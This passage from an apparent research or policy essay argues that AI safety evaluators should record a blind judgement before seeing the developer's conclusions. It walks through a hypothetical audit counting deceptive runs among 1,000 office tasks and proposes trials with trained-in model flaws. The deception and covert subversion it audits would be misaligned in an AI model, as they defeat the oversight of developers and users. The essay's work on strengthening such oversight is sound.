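The wording of a task can also reveal the developer's answer. OpenAI asked Apollo Research to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means a model covertly working against its developer. The other three are equally favourable to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers the same four subjects but phrases them as questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion. OpenAI has a good reason to state what it believes, because a precise claim is easier to refute than a vague question. But Apollo's neutral questions are a better starting point for its staff, because OpenAI's claims resemble the police forms that asked firearms examiners to match bullets to a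 gun.

METR's task at OpenAI leaves more room for independent judgement. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. It will receive both samples of what the model did and OpenAI's monitoring records, so it could examine some of the samples before learning which OpenAI had flagged.

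Critics have so far concentrated on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Such conversations can expose problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. But the evaluator also learns from them what the developer's staff believe, much as happened through corridor talk in the Rhode Island crime laboratory. The evaluator should therefore record a first judgement before talking to staff, as laboratory colleagues should before they confer.

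### An example audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a model through 1,000 simulated office tasks to see whether it deceives the people it works for. An automatic grader flags 12 runs. The developer's staff judge 11 of them harmless and one serious, and conclude that the risk of deception is very low.

The evaluator and the developer first agree on what counts as serious deception and define "very low" as no more than five seriously deceptive runs in 1,000. A colleague of the evaluator then acts as case manager, a role also used in crime laboratories. He receives the whole file and removes the developer's conclusion, the grader's flags and the staff's labels. He mixes the 12 flagged runs with 188 drawn at random from the other 988, so the evaluator cannot tell which ones were flagged.

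The evaluator receives the model, a description of the methods and the raw records of these 200 runs. She can rerun a task to see whether the model behaves the same way, and ask the case manager for facts, such as what a software tool was supposed to do. She judges seven runs serious. The case manager tells her that five were among the flagged runs and two among the 188 others. If the other unflagged runs are similar, the full set contains about 16 serious runs. Because the random sample contained only two serious runs, the true number could be anywhere from the 7 she has already found to about 39. She records that the risk is above the agreed limit, says how confident she is, and deposits a dated copy with someone outside both organisations.

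Only then does she open the developer's report and labels. She logs what she learns about each of the seven runs:

| Runs | What the report adds | Final judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flagged | A faulty tool had given the model false information | Harmless | New fact, which she confirmed in the records |
| One flagged | The instructions had allowed the action | Harmless | She had overlooked a sentence |
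| One flagged | The developer calls the model "over-eager" | Serious | The label does not change what the model did |
| One flagged | The developer also judged it serious | Serious | Agreement |
| Two unflagged | Nothing | Serious | The developer had not examined them |

Her estimate falls to about 13 serious runs, with a range from 4 to about 36. She can no longer rule out that the developer is right, so she asks for more unflagged runs. She also rechecks some runs that she and the developer had both considered harmless, to avoid questioning only their disagreements, as Anthropic's survey did with its five employees.

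The published review contains the reviewer's first judgement, her final one and the log of her changes. All three changes moved her towards the developer's view, but each has a reason that someone else can check. If the only reason logged for a change had been the developer's opinion, readers would know that she had deferred to the developer.

The most important finding came from the unflagged runs, which a non-blind evaluator could also have sampled. The blind stage adds evidence of what the evaluator concluded on her own. It also makes her less likely to judge the two unflagged runs harmless just because the developer's grader had passed them, though nobody has measured how large this effect is.

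### Objections to hiding the conclusion

The evaluator will often already know the developer's general answer. A company that releases a model has presumably decided that the risk is acceptable, and it may have said so publicly. The evaluator is then like a fingerprint verifier who receives only identifications, and so can infer the first examiner's conclusion. It is easier to hide the developer's detailed judgements, such as which runs it considered serious and how it explained them. An embedded evaluator can also record her view before the developer has reached a conclusion.

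Context is harder to withhold, because some errors come to light only in conversation with the developer. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological flaws, which METR could hardly have discovered from the results. Evaluators need such facts, but the developer can share many of them without revealing its conclusion. METR also rates whether a report explains its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. The first two ratings require reading the report, which reveals its conclusion, but evaluators can judge the claim before they read it.

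A developer might also use blinding as an excuse to withhold information. The evaluator, not the developer, should therefore decide what to leave unopened and for how long. In the example, the evaluator's own colleague holds the complete file from the first day, so the evaluator can open it at any time.

At 15 minutes per record, one person would need 50 hours, or little more than a week, to read the records of 200 runs in the blind stage. METR sent Anthropic its first draft review of the second sabotage report after two weeks, so this reading could have taken half that time. METR would probably have had to limit the blind stage to the few claims on which the conclusion most depended. More staff could read the records in parallel, but a small organisation may not have them.

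Payment and control over publication may matter more than anything an evaluator knows in advance. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it has named as an embedded evaluator, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it approves the staff Transluce sends. Developers who can block reviews can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators would reject 20 of every 100 safety findings, and developers blocked half of those rejections. Readers would then see 10 rejections among 90 published reviews, or about 11% instead of 20%.

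Blinding evaluators does not stop a developer from blocking their reviews, nor does it remove commercial ties between them and the developer. Giving up the veto over publication would probably do more good than hiding the developer's conclusion for a week. But a developer can do both, and a freely published review is more informative if readers can see what the evaluator thought before she read the developer's argument.

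The evidence for including a blind stage in AI audits comes from other fields, where conformity rates ranged from below 0.1 to 0.7. METR's many objections suggest that its reviewers do not simply follow the developer, but a comparison with blind reviewers is still needed.

Existing experiments on auditors could be adapted to make that comparison. METR's pilot review discusses two trials from 2025 in which researchers trained a flaw into a model, and human and AI auditors tried to find it. METR found the auditors' success unsurprising because the flaws were broad and easy to trigger. A new trial could give auditors both flawed and sound models and show a random half of the auditors a developer's report concluding that the model is safe. Because the researchers would know which models were flawed, they could measure how many more flaws auditors missed when they saw the report and how many fewer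 false alarms they raised. The flaws would have to be subtler than those in the 2025 trials, or nearly every auditor would find them with or without the report.
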